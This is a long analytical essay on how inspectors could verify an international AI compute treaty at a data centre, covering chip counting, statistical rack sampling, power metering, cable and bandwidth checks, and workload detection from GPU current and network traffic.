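A host that wanted to cheat would hide the banned equipment under a cover and claim it was protecting a trade secret. Inspectors couldn't detect the cheating from the cover itself, since an honest host would use the same one.

Under START, the escort had to satisfy the inspectors about each covered object, for instance by removing part of the cover, or all of it if necessary. Removing part was often enough to identify a missile, because few other objects have that shape. In a data hall, lifting a corner of the cover could show that a cage was empty or that no cable ran through a wall, but it could not distinguish a working server from a dummy with the right label, or one chip model from a faster one in the same tray.

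Alternatively, the escort could let the inspectors measure the object, and anything too small to hold a missile or another treaty item needed no further inspection. This rule would exempt very little in a data hall, where almost any cabinet could hold chips. New START also let the host put a soft cover over some objects during a neutron measurement, provided the cover couldn't mask the radiation. Inspectors can similarly tell from heat and power draw that a covered rack is running, but not which chips are inside.

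Random uncovering is more promising. If 14 of the hall's 350 racks were dummies and the inspectors had 20 racks opened fully, they would have a 57% chance of finding at least one, assuming they could recognize a dummy. But this would also expose legitimate secrets, since with monthly visits any particular rack would have about an even chance of being opened within a year. For custom boards, a single inspector from a third country could look under the cover and tell the team only whether the contents matched the declaration. Baker and colleagues note that third parties may be easier for hosts to trust but may also be less effective.

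If the host could reject even one of the 20 racks and have the inspectors draw another, their chance of catching the dummies would fall from 57% to about 20%. Recording the refusal helps only if refusing has consequences. Scher and colleagues would require chips to be off, with inspectors continually checking that they are, wherever verification couldn't give enough assurance. Applying this rule to a refused rack would remove the benefit of hiding a banned job there. But a host would lose nothing by switching off a dummy, so the inspectors should also count the rack's 72 chips as missing until they can see them.

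Inspectors could abuse these penalties to shut down a rival's computers, so the treaty would need to limit how many racks they could challenge per visit. They should also seal any cover they leave in place. In Norway, covered objects that inspectors couldn't seal were a particular problem, presumably because someone could change what was underneath after the inspectors had looked.

Under these rules, inspectors can reasonably accept covers on labels, screens and most cages in exchange for access. Covers on custom chips are much harder to justify unless the host lets someone look inside.

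### Leaving with photographs and notes

New START's photography rules would need few changes. When a question arose about an object, the inspectors and the escort used the camera's screen to agree on the view. The escort placed a measuring stick beside the object and took the picture with the host's camera on a tripod. Once the inspectors had checked that the first print was sharp, the escort made two more for the report, and both sides signed them. The object had to fill at least 80% of the picture's height or width, which left less room for secrets in the background.

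In a data hall, the camera should have no wireless connection, and its memory card should stay on site. Both teams would examine each print for readable labels, open screens and reflections. If the host wanted to mask a detail, the inspectors would first compare the unmasked print with the object. The two teams could jointly seal any disputed print in an envelope and leave it at the site.

Inspectors' notes are harder to handle. The Norwegian hosts controlled them with numbered pads, but the chemical treaty gives inspectors' papers the same protection as a diplomat's. Under that treaty, the host can ask for copies of data about its site, and at the end the two sides sign a list of the material leaving with the team. An AI treaty could have inspectors take notes in the hall on a standard form that the host could check, then write their private assessments in a room where the host couldn't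 read them.

Baker and colleagues describe a range of limits on what human auditors may learn, from a single yes-or-no result to unlimited detail. A form with one yes-or-no answer for each of 20 racks would be near the strict end, but it wouldn't limit what the inspectors remembered. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors, but few experts would accept that for long. The host could instead ask for inspectors who know little about AI hardware. Such inspectors would take fewer useful ideas home, but a dummy rack would be more likely to fool them.

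## How could inspectors confirm how many chips there are and how they are connected?

Inspectors would start a chip count with the register that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires. For the invented facility, the register would list 100,800 serial numbers. The host should submit it before learning the date of a visit. Otherwise, the host could edit the list to match the chips it had ready to show.

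Inspectors can check part of the register remotely before they visit. The host needs to explain any serial number that appears twice, that the manufacturer never issued, or that belongs to a chip sold to a buyer in another country.

### From the list to an open tray

On arrival, the inspectors post someone at every exit. Baker recommends checking anything that leaves a room the team has not yet inspected, because the host could otherwise move chips around the building before the inspectors count them. Four pairs of inspectors then walk the four halls at the same time, counting the racks and the trays in each rack. At 15 seconds per rack, this takes about an hour and a half.

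So far the inspectors know only how many cabinets look right. They pick some racks at random. Staff then move the work on those racks to other chips and slide out a tray. The inspectors count its four chips, compare the board with a reference photograph and read the serial numbers.

A printed serial number is weak evidence, as the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case showed. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip itself, where inspectors can read it electronically as well as by eye. But a host could put a cheap computer inside a dummy tray and have it report any serial number.

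A secret key inside the chip allows a better test. The inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Staff should unplug the tray's network cables first, so that a dummy chip can't forward the number to a real one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart point out that NVIDIA's H100 already has such a key, but they doubt that existing chips could keep it secret from the most capable states. Software such as Fleet Intelligence could run a similar check on every enrolled chip, and inspectors could judge whether to believe the results by comparing them with what they found in the opened trays.

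Inspectors also need to know that the chip is no faster than the declared model. A timed calculation can reveal a chip that is too slow but not one that is too fast, because the host can slow a chip down for the test. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a few chips closely. Shavit suggests that a host that doesn't want inspectors in its building could remove sensitive parts, such as storage, and send sampled chips to a neutral site. He would also have inspectors look for physical damage, since most attacks on a chip's security features leave marks that are hard to hide.

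Finally, the inspectors seal each rack they have opened so that the host can't move a checked tray to another hall and present it again.

### How many racks to open

Suppose the host has altered *d* of the site's *N* racks, and inspectors open *n* racks at random. Any particular altered rack escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they can accept, call it β, and set the two equal:

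(1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup> = β

Taking the *d*-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the number of racks to open:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

A statistics manual from the IAEA (1982) uses this rule for nuclear material. To find *d*, inspectors divide the amount of material whose loss would matter by the amount in each container. In one example, a plant has 12,000 items holding 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items. To keep the chance of missing all 75 at 5%, they check 470 items.

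With the same 5% chance, inspectors at the invented facility would need these samples. The times assume five pairs of inspectors, with each pair taking half an hour per rack.

| Altered racks | Chips in those racks | Racks to open | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1,330 | 133 hours |
| 5 | 360 | 632 | 63 hours |
| 14 | 1,008 | 270 | 27 hours |
| 50 | 3,600 | 82 | 8 hours |
| 140 | 10,080 | 30 | 3 hours |

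The top row shows the standard that the draft treaty implies. To enforce it by sampling, inspectors would have to open 95% of the site, so sampling would save them little work. The 14-rack standard is much more practical. Checking 270 racks with two inspectors per rack would take about 34 person-days. For comparison, a full inventory at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, according to an IAEA description that Baker cites.

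The rule slightly overestimates how many racks inspectors need to open, because it doesn't account for inspectors never opening the same rack twice. For 14 altered racks, the exact number is 269. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards, a difference hardly worth arguing over with a host.

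If the inspectors picked one of the four halls at random and looked only there, they would have at most a 25% chance of catching a host that had put all 14 altered racks in a single hall, however many racks they opened. Under the IAEA manual, inspectors apply the rule to each group of items separately, as if the whole violation might be in that group. In the facility, they would open 68 racks in each hall, or 272 in total. The host's chance of escaping detection would then be no more than about 5%, whether it put all 14 altered racks in one hall or spread them over all four.

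Inspectors can also spread the work over four visits a year. Opening 73 racks on each visit would give the same 95% chance of detection overall, and five pairs could finish each visit in a working day. But the 95% figure holds only if the racks stay altered all year. A host that removed chips for three months would face one visit, with a 53% chance of detection.

### When opening a rack reveals nothing

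All these numbers hold only if opening a rack always reveals the change. If inspectors recognized a dummy only half the time, they would have to open 540 racks instead of 270. If they recognized fewer than about 19% of dummies, opening every rack in the building would still leave more than a 5% chance of missing all 14.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of spotting each dummy. A host would probably build 14 identical dummies, and an inspector who missed one would miss the rest. A better identity test therefore helps more than a bigger sample.

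The host could also make smaller changes to more racks. Nuclear inspectors plan for a similar tactic. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the IAEA's three categories: gross defects, where most or all of the material in an item is missing; partial defects, where some is missing; and bias defects, where the loss per item is so small that only the most precise instruments can detect it. To steal the same amount, a thief who takes less from each item has to take from more items. Inspectors therefore use a quick test on many items and a precise one on fewer.

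In the data center, a gross defect would be a dummy rack. For a partial defect, the host might replace one tray with a dummy in each of 252 racks, which would remove 1,008 chips, as many as 14 full racks hold. If inspectors pulled out all 18 trays in every rack they opened, they would need to open only 17 racks to have a 95% chance of finding a dummy tray. If they instead pulled out one random tray from each of 270 racks, they would have about a 93% chance of finding a dummy tray. The same method would give them a 95% chance of detecting the fraud if the host had used 14 dummy racks instead.

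The single-tray method is more efficient. It covers both kinds of cheating with 270 trays, or 1,080 chips, whereas opening 270 racks completely would mean handling 4,860 trays. But the half-hour per rack allows only for counting and identity checks. Shavit's planning figure for inspections that include a search for tampering is at least 1,000 chips per inspector per year. At 1,000 chips per year, the sample would take ten inspectors more than a month, so they would have to limit the tamper checks to a few trays.

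A bias defect might be a chip that is 5% faster than declared. Inspectors would eventually sample such a chip, but they probably wouldn't notice the difference. Under a treaty with thresholds in the thousands of chips, they could ignore such defects.

### Chips in rooms that nobody declared

Even a perfect sample of the declared racks would not reveal racks hidden behind a false wall. Baker proposes that inspectors visit the areas that supposedly contain no chips and verify the building's design, as nuclear inspectors do. Between visits, cameras or microphones could detect construction inside, and satellites could detect it outside.

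A secret room for 14 racks would need to be only about 8.4 meters long and 2.2 meters deep, assuming each rack is 60 centimeters wide and 1.2 meters deep, with a meter of space behind it. A survey accurate to ten centimeters would easily reveal a gap of that size. The main uncertainty is in the parts of the building that inspectors can't enter or measure from both sides, such as basements, plant rooms and offices that belong to another tenant. A secret room would still need thick power cables and cooling pipes, so inspectors should follow these from the main supply and ask about any branch that disappears into a wall.

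Perimeter monitoring is meant to detect chips that leave or arrive between visits. If guards working for the treaty body opened a random 10% of outgoing boxes, they would almost certainly catch a host smuggling out 252 trays in separate boxes. But at the same search rate, a host that put all 14 racks in one truck would have a 90% chance of going undetected. The guards should therefore search every vehicle large enough to carry a rack and use random checks only for small boxes.

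Monitoring a data center's doors can't reveal chips that were already inside when the monitoring began. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the plants that make them, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. This would help with new chips, but for the millions already sold, inspectors would depend on sales records and a careful first search of the building.

### Power as a check on the count

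Every working chip uses electricity, so inspectors can compare the power a site draws with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the invented facility would draw 131 megawatts, or about 94 kilowatts per rack. Racks of newer chips use more, but the percentages would be similar.

Fourteen extra racks would add 1.3 megawatts, or 1% of this site's load. A commercial billing meter typically has an error of 0.5% or less, but 0.5% of the load is the power used by seven racks. If the meter on the main supply read 0.5% low and the meters on the declared racks read 0.5% high, the two errors together would hide all 14.

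Uncertainty about the expected power is a bigger problem. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so if inspectors misjudged the average load by 10%, the error would equal 140 racks. Cooling adds to the uncertainty because its power use varies with the weather. If cooling used 20% as much power as the racks and inspectors misjudged it by 10%, the error would equal 28 racks. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers. Under the draft treaty, states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware, partly to make monitoring easier.

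Inspectors would do best to meter power use wherever possible instead of estimating it. With meters on the main supply, the declared racks and the cooling plant, they could look for power that enters the building but reaches none of the declared equipment. The metering would have to be continuous, since a host could switch off its secret racks during a visit. Inspectors would also have to look for generators, because one large diesel unit could run 14 racks without drawing on the main supply.

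During a visit, inspectors could also check a selected rack by watching its power meter while staff run an agreed calculation on it. An empty cabinet would draw almost no power. A cabinet full of electric heaters could draw the expected power but could not return the right answer, so inspectors should check both the power and the answer.

With these margins, a power check might reveal a secret hall but would be unlikely to reveal a secret closet.

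### Spares, repairs and broken chips

Because chips fail, a count is unlikely to match a list drawn up a month earlier. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory.

At the same rate, the invented facility would have about 25 such faults a day. The rate comes from an old example with older chips, and technicians can often fix a fault by restarting the machine. But if each fault led to a replacement, the host would replace about 2,250 chips in the 90 days between updates to the draft treaty's register, more than twice the number in 14 racks. A host that wanted to divert a thousand chips could write them off as broken, and the figure would look normal.

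Repairs also make seals less useful. If staff pulled one tray for each fault, they would open the average rack every 56 days, and about four-fifths of the racks would have a broken seal after 90 days. Seals would still protect the count while inspectors carried it out. They would also work well on a store of spares, which staff open less often and could open on a schedule.

Nuclear inspectors track material that moves by taking the opening stock, adding what arrived, subtracting what left and comparing the result with what is there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". In a uranium plant it is rarely zero because every measurement has an error, and the IAEA manual covers the case of a thief who removes material without altering any records, hoping the loss will pass for error. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly and ask the host to locate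 any missing chip by its serial number.

Suppose the facility starts a quarter with 100,800 installed chips and 2,016 spares. Staff replace 300 trays, using 1,200 spare chips and sending 1,200 suspect ones to the repair room. They ship 800 of these to the manufacturer and receive 600 replacements. At the end of the quarter, inspectors should find 100,800 chips in the racks, 1,416 on the spares shelf and 400 in the repair room. The manufacturer should confirm that it still owes the host 200 replacements. If it has no record of the shipment, the host must explain where the 800 chips went.

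The draft treaty closes one loophole by treating broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction. Its transfer rule would be harder to follow, because the host would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval each time it moved chips. A site with 25 faults a day can't do that for every tray, but it could send trays for repair in monthly batches.

Baker describes another useful rule, modeled on an IAEA practice, that would require sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving them and shipping them out. Without it, a host that couldn't produce the chip with a particular serial number could always say it had just shipped it.

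### Following the cables

The register also has to describe how the chips connect. The draft treaty's 25-gigabit rule matters mainly for small groups of chips in separate places, since chips at one site count as a cluster however they are connected. At a declared site, inspectors would need to know the wiring to check any limit on what the chips may do together. For example, the draft would allow the treaty body to restrict the bandwidth and delay between chips so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones.

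The connections inside a rack are fairly easy to check. Inspectors can count the nine switch trays and confirm that no NVLink cable leaves the cabinet. They should treat each rack as fully connected, because the hardware can link all its chips even if the host has divided the rack with software.

The links between racks take more work to confirm. A cable runs from each interconnect port to a switch, often through a patch panel, and other switches connect these switches to one another. To trace a cable, an inspector picks a port and asks staff to follow the cable to its far end. Staff can also unplug the cable briefly while a second inspector watches which light goes out on the switch.

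The sampling rule for racks also works for cables. If the host had secretly run 500 of a hall's 25,200 interconnect cables to another hall, inspectors would have to trace 151 cables to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. If there were only one illegal cable, they would have to trace 23,940 to have the same chance of finding it. Random tracing can therefore show whether the host's diagram is broadly accurate, but it can't enforce a rule that a single cable could violate.

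A switch inventory helps because it shows what the host could connect. Suppose each switch has 64 ports, half for chips and half for links to other switches. A hall with about 25,200 chips would need 788 switches just to give every chip a port. If the host says its racks work separately, the ports meant for other switches should be empty, and there should be no second layer of switches to connect them. A few hundred extra switches in a storeroom would not prove a violation, but they would show that the host could reconnect the hall quickly.

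With all these checks, inspectors can confirm the wiring only on the day of the visit. Shavit suggests exempting some chips from monitoring, for education or small research projects, if their connections make them useless for large-scale training. He leaves open how a verifier could later confirm how the operator had connected them, and an inspector couldn't confirm it from a cable diagram either. Inspectors would need seals on ducts and cameras pointed at the switches to detect wiring changes between visits.

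### Testing a limit on bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart calculate a possible bandwidth limit for their groups of 128 chips, using figures from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. When several groups train one model together in the usual way, each group must send and receive updates at about 131 gigabytes per second. A group that only answers text questions needs about 85 kilobytes per second. Training needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

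A cheating host would try to narrow that gap. Based on experiments with smaller models, Scher and Thiergart assume that groups could compress their updates 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, so they would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow even this method about 100-fold. They also consider splitting the model's layers among the groups, and estimate that training under the limit would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, even with a 100-fold improvement in efficiency.

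The invented facility's racks would fit this scheme awkwardly. Two racks hold 144 chips, which exceeds the limit of 128, so each rack would have to be its own group. A single interconnect port can carry 100 gigabytes per second, 800,000 times the proposed bandwidth limit, so one forgotten cable between groups would defeat the scheme.

It would be better to ban the interconnect cables. Inspectors could then check every port in a hall in a couple of hours, since a port closed with a sealed plug is much easier to check than a cable that runs under the floor. Each rack would communicate with the outside through one slow device that both sides had examined. The storage and management networks would need the same limit, because a host could otherwise use them to carry updates. Scher and Thiergart also warn about hidden communication devices, which inspectors would have to search for when they opened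 racks.

To test the slow device, inspectors could ask staff to send a 10-megabyte file of random data from one rack to another. At the device's speed limit, the transfer should take 80 seconds. If it took one second, the host would have broken the rule. An 80-second transfer wouldn't prove compliance, because the host might have slowed the link just for the test, so the test is useful only alongside a physical check of the device and its ports.

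Loading the Llama model at the proposed bandwidth limit would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating host could use these openings to exchange training updates between groups of chips. But at Meta's training pace, each group would complete almost 28,000 steps between openings, compared with at most 500 in the experiments they cite. The openings therefore look fairly safe, though the largest of those experiments used models with a tiny fraction of Llama's parameters.

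A more serious weakness is that developers may come to use most of their computing to generate training data rather than to update a model's weights. Racks could generate this data under a strict bandwidth limit because text files are small. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits might not slow this kind of training much. Inspectors would then be enforcing a bandwidth limit that no longer restricted the training the treaty was meant to restrict.

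### Checking a network map without taking it

Inspectors could do all this faster with a complete map of the network, but a host would have good reason to refuse to provide one. The map would show how many chips each customer can use together, and might reveal how the company divides a model among its chips in training. A saboteur could use it to find the few switches whose failure would shut down a data hall, and a hacker would learn which machines control the others and how to reach them.

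The inspectors need to know only that the host has a true map and can't change it after learning which links they will check. The host could write a separate entry for each cable, listing only the numbered ports at either end, and compute a hash of each entry, as the teams at Jülich did with their files. It would give the inspectors the hashes with its declaration and keep the entries. On the day of the visit, the inspectors would choose 151 cables in a hall, and the host would reveal those entries. If an entry didn't match its hash, or a cable didn't connect the listed ports, the inspectors would know that the map was false.

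The host would have to add a long random number to each entry before computing the hash. Otherwise an inspector could compute the hash of every possible pair of ports and reconstruct the whole map. Inspectors would still learn 151 links per visit, and after enough visits they could piece together much of the layout. The host could slow this by renumbering the ports and submitting new hashes after each inspection.

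The hashes can't reveal a cable that the host left off the map. To find one, inspectors would have to choose ports in the hall at random and ask the host for the matching entries. The sample should include some ports that the host says are empty.

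## How could inspectors tell what kind of work the chips do without reading it?

Even with an accurate chip count and cable map, inspectors don't know what the chips are computing. They need instruments to find out, but an instrument sensitive enough to distinguish training from inference may also pick up part of a model or a customer's question. The two sides therefore have to agree on the instruments before anyone brings one into a data hall.

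### Agreeing on a short list of devices

Arms control treaties limit inspectors to a restricted instrument set, a list of approved devices with limits on what each may record. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's secretariat prepares the list and the member states approve it. The host can examine every item when the inspectors enter the country and reject anything that doesn't match its approved description. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could also leave equipment in the host country between inspections, in tamper-proof containers inside a room that neither side could open alone.

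An equipment list for data centers would have to name the devices and also limit how they work. An entry for a current probe, for example, might set how many readings it takes per second, how long it stores them and what it may send out. Phones, ordinary laptops and anything with a radio would stay outside.

Each device has to satisfy both the host, who wants proof that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors, who want proof that the host hasn't altered it to give a reassuring result. Letting one side check the device last makes the other more nervous, because anyone alone with it could change it.

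It helps if the two countries design the device together, as Britain and Norway did with the information barrier for their warhead exercises. The device should also be simple, because engineers from both countries can check every part of a sensor that runs on a small processor, but could never check all the software in a laptop.

Even if the design is sound, the unit in the hall may not match it, so each side should also take some units apart. Suppose a factory delivers 40 identical probes and each side picks ten at random to dismantle, leaving 20 to install. If one side had altered ten of the 40, the other side's sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one altered probe. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 25%.

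Inspectors can accept those odds, since a host that rigs one probe hides only one tray. The host faces a greater risk, because a single leaking device could give away a model. It needs a limit that holds even if the device is malicious. An information barrier provides that limit by having the device analyze its measurement internally and release only an agreed answer. If every tray in the invented facility had a device that could report only "alarm" or "no alarm" once an hour, the 25,200 devices together would release about 76 kilobytes a day. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take around 36,000 years. A few kilobytes could still hold a password or a description of a training method, so the host would also want to fix the timing and format of the reports.

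The barrier also makes disputes harder to settle. The British and Norwegian device deleted its measurements, so nobody could have rechecked them after a red light. In a data center, the two sides could keep the raw readings in a safe with two locks and open it together after an alarm.

Inspectors could use five main methods to check the type of work.

| Method | Input | What inspectors see | Secret most at risk | Maturity |
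|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical sensing | Current drawn by the chips | Alarm or no alarm | Model design, possibly weights and customer text | Experiments on single GPUs |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips | Match or mismatch with the declaration | Weights, customer data | Proposed designs |
| Recomputation | Declared code, model and data | Match or mismatch | Everything loaded for the check | Proposed designs |
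| Hardware attestation | Signed record of the software on a chip | Approved or unapproved software | Code, if someone must review it | Basic versions in commercial use |
| Cryptographic proof | A committed model and its answers | Valid or invalid proof | Very little | Prototypes for inference |

### Measuring a GPU's current

A GPU's current changes with the kind of calculation it is doing. In training, the chip runs examples through the model, works out how each weight should change, and then applies the changes. This last step mostly moves data in and out of memory, which produces a short, recognizable dip in the current. In inference, the chip only runs inputs through the model, so it skips this step.

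In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outsider could identify the work from such patterns. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changing current without cutting the cable, around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

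The chip also reports its own power use, but the host controls the software that passes on the readings and could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. The host would have to change the work itself to fool an external probe.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising AI training. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one only 48–88% of the time, until they added a rule that looked for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed AI training by 28–69%. These are good results, but software trained on known disguises may fail to detect a new one.

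*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids part of this problem by giving the detector only examples of permitted work. The detector then flags anything sufficiently different as suspicious. To hide training, the host therefore has to make it look like the declared work, which should be harder than making it look unlike known training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was idling and the two phases of inference, reading a prompt and generating an answer. The detector scored each five-second window by how much it differed from the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of their windows would score above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive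 windows exceeded the threshold, to avoid reacting to brief spikes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of training, open or disguised | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Short episodes of training hidden among inference | All 188 detected |
| Median delay before an alarm | 3.0 seconds |
| False alarms | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |
| Idling, when the permitted recordings left it out | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
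| Hidden training, after training had contaminated the permitted recordings | Could go undetected, with no alarm on permitted work |

The false-alarm figure is only weakly reassuring because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it was generating answers, but with so little data, the true rate during that work could still be as high as six an hour. The delay figure leaves out 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on.

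An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran ordinary programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged a program that did all the calculations of training and then discarded the weight updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### A bad reference recording

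The recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference, are the easiest part of this method to attack because the host controls the chip while the inspectors make them. Inspectors would notice if the reference left out a permitted activity, because the detector would raise constant alarms. But if the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may learn to accept training and raise no alarm.

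When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely. Inspectors could test a suspect monitor by having staff run some known training, but this monitor would have passed because it still flagged ordinary training more than 99% of the time. Kimpson therefore recommends test jobs that resemble the permitted work as closely as a hidden job might.

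This is the initialization problem from the warhead exercises, but unlike warhead inspectors, data center inspectors can ask the host to start again from a known state. They could have staff disconnect a rack, clear its memory, load the declared model and feed it inputs the inspectors chose. A separate computer could then check the answers.

Inspectors would also have to return for new recordings, because a reference that Kimpson recorded in a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the windows of answer generation from other days. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifiers instead record the permitted work on their own hardware. That would keep the host away from the recording, but the pattern would then have to carry over from the verifiers' chips to the host's.

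The method suits a hall that runs a fixed set of models for months. A cloud operator whose customers change their software every day would have to declare every new kind of job or accept constant alarms. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow.

### From one GPU to a data hall

Kimpson's experiment does not show how well the method would work across a whole hall. The H200 in both studies had its own power cable, but in the invented facility four GPUs and two general-purpose processors share a tray. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs, or a large model running on thousands of them.

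If a probe on each tray worked equally well, each would raise one false alarm every 8.8 hours, and all 25,200 together would raise nearly 2,900 an hour. At Kimpson's sampling rate, they would also produce about 870 terabytes of readings a day, so each probe would have to analyze its own readings.

Inspectors could use far fewer probes. A training run on 1,008 chips would occupy 252 trays, and about 300 randomly placed probes would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of those trays. The host must not know where the probes are, or it will train on trays without them. To hide them, every tray could carry an identical sealed box, with probes in only 300 of the boxes. If 50 of the host's staff took 15 minutes per tray, they could fit all the boxes in about 16 working days.

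Three hundred probes would still produce about 34 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore single alarms and add up how long each tray spent in alarm. At H100 speed, 1,008 chips would need nearly 12 days to reach the draft treaty's threshold, and any tray involved would be in alarm for much of that time, while the false alarms in the experiment were brief. But a software update that changed the pattern on every tray at once would raise all the totals, so inspectors would need to know about it beforehand.

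The probes could also expose the host's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights and to reconstruct users' text. Probes that take fewer readings per second would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that detection hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, about 39,000 a second instead of ten million. They didn't measure leakage, so a host would want its own engineers to try to extract secrets from the recordings before it agreed to a sampling rate.

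Both studies used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which offers GPUs with measuring equipment already attached, so other researchers can test new disguises without building their own laboratory. Because both studies used the same type of chip, their agreement is little evidence about other chips. Amodo's Tom Milton discussed verification technology for an AI slowdown in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, on October 23, 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) recommends the interview as a starting point for newcomers.

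### Tapping the links between chips

The cables between chips carry much better evidence than the power cable, including the updates that chips exchange in training. A network tap copies this traffic so a computer can compare it with the work the host declared. Baker and colleagues consider taps promising for existing data centers because some versions could be added to chips already in use. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips.

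*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps as the default way to capture evidence. A separate computer with no outside connection evaluates the evidence, so the recording device can be simple enough for both sides to check. The recorded traffic would be detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model, which hardware processed it, and when.

A tap can't store all the traffic, because one interconnect port at full speed would produce about 8,600 terabytes a day and the invented facility has 100,800 such ports. But the tap could keep only a hash of each second's traffic. At 32 bytes per hash, the whole site would produce about 280 gigabytes a day, which fits on one ordinary drive. Inspectors could later pick a port and a second at random and ask the host to reproduce the traffic. If its hash matched the stored one, they would know that the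 host had shown them what passed through the cable.

Taps on the interconnect would miss work that stayed inside one rack. That gap is tolerable for a ban on large training runs, because a single rack of 72 chips at H100 speed would need more than five months to reach the draft treaty's threshold. Under a stricter limit, the two sides would need access to the links inside the rack, which are faster and much harder to reach.

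The more basic difficulty is interpreting the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to show from this traffic that a cluster did only the work its operator claimed. The host could encrypt or rearrange the data so that outsiders couldn't understand it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the permitted formats, which would give the host less freedom to improve its software.

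A tap is the riskiest instrument on the list for the host, because model weights and customers' questions may pass through it. The taps and the computer that evaluates their recordings should therefore never leave the building, and the inspectors should receive only the final answer.

### Doing a sample of the work again

With recomputation, inspectors test the host's account of its work by having a computer repeat some of that work. For every job, the host records the code, the model, the inputs and the outputs, and immediately gives the inspectors a hash of the record. The job scheduler's logs could supply the list of jobs. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The host loads them onto a small cluster in a locked room, the cluster repeats the calculations, and the inspectors check whether the results match the recorded outputs.

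As with the cable map, the hash stops the host from rewriting a record later. But both sides have to trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues call for small clusters that the two sides can guard together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes repeating the calculation on several different machines. The host's country could supply one machine and the inspectors' country another. If the results differed, both sides would know that one of the machines was faulty or rigged, but not which one.

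The cluster could be small. If the invented facility divided each rack's work into one-minute pieces, it would produce about two million pieces a day. If the host spread a secret run at the draft treaty's threshold over a month and covered it with false records, about 0.4% of the records would be false. By rechecking 26 pieces a day, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one with a false record within the month. A single trusted rack of the same kind could do this rechecking in less than half an hour a day, plus the time to load the models.

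These odds depend on the false records failing the test. GPUs add numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and the rounding errors vary with it, so even an honest result may not match exactly and would then fail a hash comparison. The host would have to use software that always gives the same result, or the cluster would have to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit.

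A host could also list the same piece of real work twice and use the freed time for something else. Rerunning the calculation would produce a match for both entries. To prevent this, inspectors need evidence that ties each record to particular chips at a particular time, which taps and power sensors provide.

It is harder to catch a host that declares a genuine job but overstates how long it took. An extra 14 seconds in every hour would add up to the missing 0.4%, though constant switching between jobs would slow the hidden run. Baker and colleagues want better models of how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use. Kimpson reports from work with Baker and Graham that estimates of hidden computing from power readings become much tighter once the verifier can repeat the declared work.

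Recomputation exposes more secrets to the checking equipment than any other method, because the trusted cluster must hold the weights, the code and the customers' data at once. The working paper's defenses include isolation from outside networks, physical monitoring and memory wiping, which Amodo has begun to test. Even so, an AI company would probably begin with an old model or one it has already published.

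### Signed reports from the chips

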